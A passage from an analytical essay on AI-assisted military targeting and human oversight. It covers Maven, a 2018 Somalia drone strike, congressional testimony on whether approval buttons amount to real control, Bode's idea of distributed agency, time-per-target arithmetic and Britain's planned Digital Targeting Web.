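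One strike from the later period shows how hard it is to separate the causes. On 1 April 2018, an American drone attack on a pickup truck killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. According to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), a task force had watched live video of everyone who got into the truck and mistaken the woman and child for one adult man. The Intercept blames confused and sometimes inexperienced people working under the loosened rules. In a before-and-after comparison, this strike falls in the period "after Maven" whether or not anyone used the software.

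Isolating Maven's effect would require comparing strikes that involved it with similar strikes, under the same rules, that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved Maven, and Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed. The study is more useful for checking the promise that AI makes attacks more careful, since the records show no sign of improvement in Somalia. Even this is not conclusive, because deaths might have risen further under the looser rules without Maven.

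### "Humans make decisions"

In spring 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." He added that AI was not making lethal decisions. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that operators and their commanders, not the software, are accountable for whether the military uses AI lawfully.

Witnesses at a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026 questioned this assurance. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a bad recommendation and intervene in time. She also said that AI in Ukraine had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that such speed makes it hard to tell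 whether any meaningful human judgement took place.

Hegseth and Mysyshyn could both be right, because he was talking about who gives the approval and she was talking about whether that person has good enough reasons to give or refuse it. The formal record of an approval supports only his point. To assess hers, an investigator would want to know how long the approver had, what evidence was on the screen and how often people in that job reject a recommendation. Even a very low rejection rate could be due to either too little scrutiny or excellent software. A force could find out which by putting known false targets into its exercises and counting how many its staff catch.

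The hearing opened with a case from Kirkuk in 2004. An American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were a bridegroom's brothers, firing in celebration. Software that reported a machine gun firing from a car would have been correct, and an approver who saw only that report would have had little reason to refuse. Some soldiers would have fired too, but Ellison was close enough to see signs that this might not be an attack.

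Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautioned against blaming AI for everything. He told the commission that it can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in images, the kind of check people failed to make at Minab. He added that a machine works within rules people set, including the level of civilian harm they accept. Joseph Chapa, the former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to pay less attention to how autonomous a system is and more to whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails and whether anyone can audit it. Small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce very different outputs, so testing the system under one set of conditions may not predict how it performs under another.

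### Distributed agency

Ingvild Bode, who studied air-defence crews with Watts, calls what happens between people and software "distributed agency". In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, she defines human agency as the ability to make choices and act. She argues that this ability changes when people share parts of their thinking with a machine. The choice then comes out of the interaction, and studying the person and the software separately cannot explain it. She and Anna Nadibaidze set out an earlier version in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024).

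Ekelhof's distributed control mostly concerns how work is divided among people. An investigator could, in principle, list which analyst, planner or commander made each decision. Distributed agency means that each of those decisions may itself be shared between a person and software. Suppose a commander has 200 possible targets and picks one of the five that the software ranks highest. She has made a real choice among the five, but the software removed the other 195 from consideration. It makes little sense to ask what percentage of the choice was hers. Having two more officers check the decision would help if they searched the full list, but would do very little if they looked at the same five.

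Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum according to how much room they leave for human choice. An analyst who asks a program to find all images of one bridge keeps most of that choice, while a crew with seconds to accept a recommended shot keeps very little. She wants armed forces to map their own practices on this spectrum and then decide which ones to allow. In her view, a strong role for the machine may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets.

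If people describe software as sharing in the agency, a commander could claim that part of the decision belonged to the machine. Bode would reject this excuse. She stresses that designers' choices shape every such system, and warns that the person at the end may get the blame for a process they hardly influenced. But her spectrum has no units, so two observers could place the same headquarters at different points on it.

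*Fighting with Data*, a military monograph (Pfaff, 2026), also argues that AI redistributes thinking across people, data, models and institutions. It proposes evaluating the whole arrangement by three kinds of "fit": whether it makes the situation easier to understand, whether it supports sound reasoning under uncertainty, and whether feedback improves later decisions. Checking the third would have exposed a problem at Minab before the attack, because an analyst's correction never reached the targeting database.

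### How many minutes does each target get?

War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This is correct for one person who makes every decision in turn and never sleeps. For a larger staff, the calculation is:

minutes per target = (reviewers × hours each spends reviewing × 60) ÷ (targets × people who must review each target)

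The thousand targets a day in the table come from Kurilla's figure. The staffing is assumed, because the Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets or for how long.

| Assumed staffing | Average time per review |
|---|---|
| One approver, 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| One approver, 12 hours | 43 seconds |
| Ten reviewers, 12 hours each, one person per target | 7.2 minutes |
| Ten reviewers, 12 hours each, three people per target | 2.4 minutes |
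| 42 reviewers, 12 hours each, one person per target | 30 minutes |

A force can therefore give each target half an hour if it has enough qualified reviewers. Analysts may have worked on a planned target for months before a war begins, so the average understates the care behind planned attacks. It can also be too high, because reviewers may spend part of their shift in meetings or most of their time on difficult targets.

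Extra reviewers don't help a single commander who has to weigh the expected civilian harm of each attack against its military advantage. At ten minutes per attack, that commander can judge 72 in a 12-hour day. Judging a thousand in a day would take 14 such commanders, or much less than ten minutes for each attack. Faster software can therefore change who decides even if it never approves an attack, because commanders have to delegate authority to more junior officers to keep up.

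The figures reported from Gaza show why a short review can be tempting. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds each, but more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. Seventeen people could finish the shorter review in one long shift.

### Which judgements to keep for people

The essay in War on the Rocks argues that Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight while working at the speed AI allows. It says allied governments should agree which judgements should remain human before they fully integrate these systems. It emphasises a division in British targeting doctrine, under which a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether it should.

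The essay gives the example of an enemy commander in a crowded district. Attacking him would be lawful, and he is about to leave, but he is in contact with a group that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and his compound stands near an important cultural site. These considerations have no common measure, so the decision cannot be calculated, and a person has to weigh them and answer for the result.

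The essay also proposes a second AI system that challenges each of the first system's recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could catch an outdated record or a nearby clinic much faster than a tired reviewer. It would be less likely to catch an error that both systems share, for instance because they draw on the same database. The essay acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and that software may have narrowed the options before a commander sees them.

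Requiring a person's final approval would not have helped Christo, whose analyst did approve. The choices that shaped his case came earlier, when somebody set the threshold and allowed three minutes for the review. A commander could take personal responsibility for both settings, as commanders already do for limits on collateral damage. A military could also require someone to confirm a target's identity from a source the software had not used. Mysyshyn's proposals for testing fit this approach. Military Times reports that she wants tests, under realistic time pressure, of whether operators can interrupt a system and whether investigators can trace its decisions. Feldstein wants the Pentagon to review operations afterwards to find out whether AI-assisted systems identified the right targets.

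International rules for AI decision support are further off. The definition of autonomous weapons in the United Nations talks excludes systems like Maven, which only identify targets. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2025) recommends that states consider whether decision support needs its own multilateral process. The ICRC has identified uncertainties and biases in the software, in its users and in the interaction between them, so rules that covered only the software would miss part of the problem.

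Britain is building a system of this kind. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised a "Digital Targeting Web" by 2027, at a cost of more than £1 billion, to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The army tested related technology in Estonia in 2025 under Project ASGARD. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir that includes planning and targeting. British policy since 2022 has rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A targeting web with a person approving each attack would appear to satisfy that wording, however little time the person had. The two advisers in British doctrine would still need to read each file. If the web produces targets faster than they can read, commanders will have to hold some targets back or attack them without a proper answer to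 whether they should.
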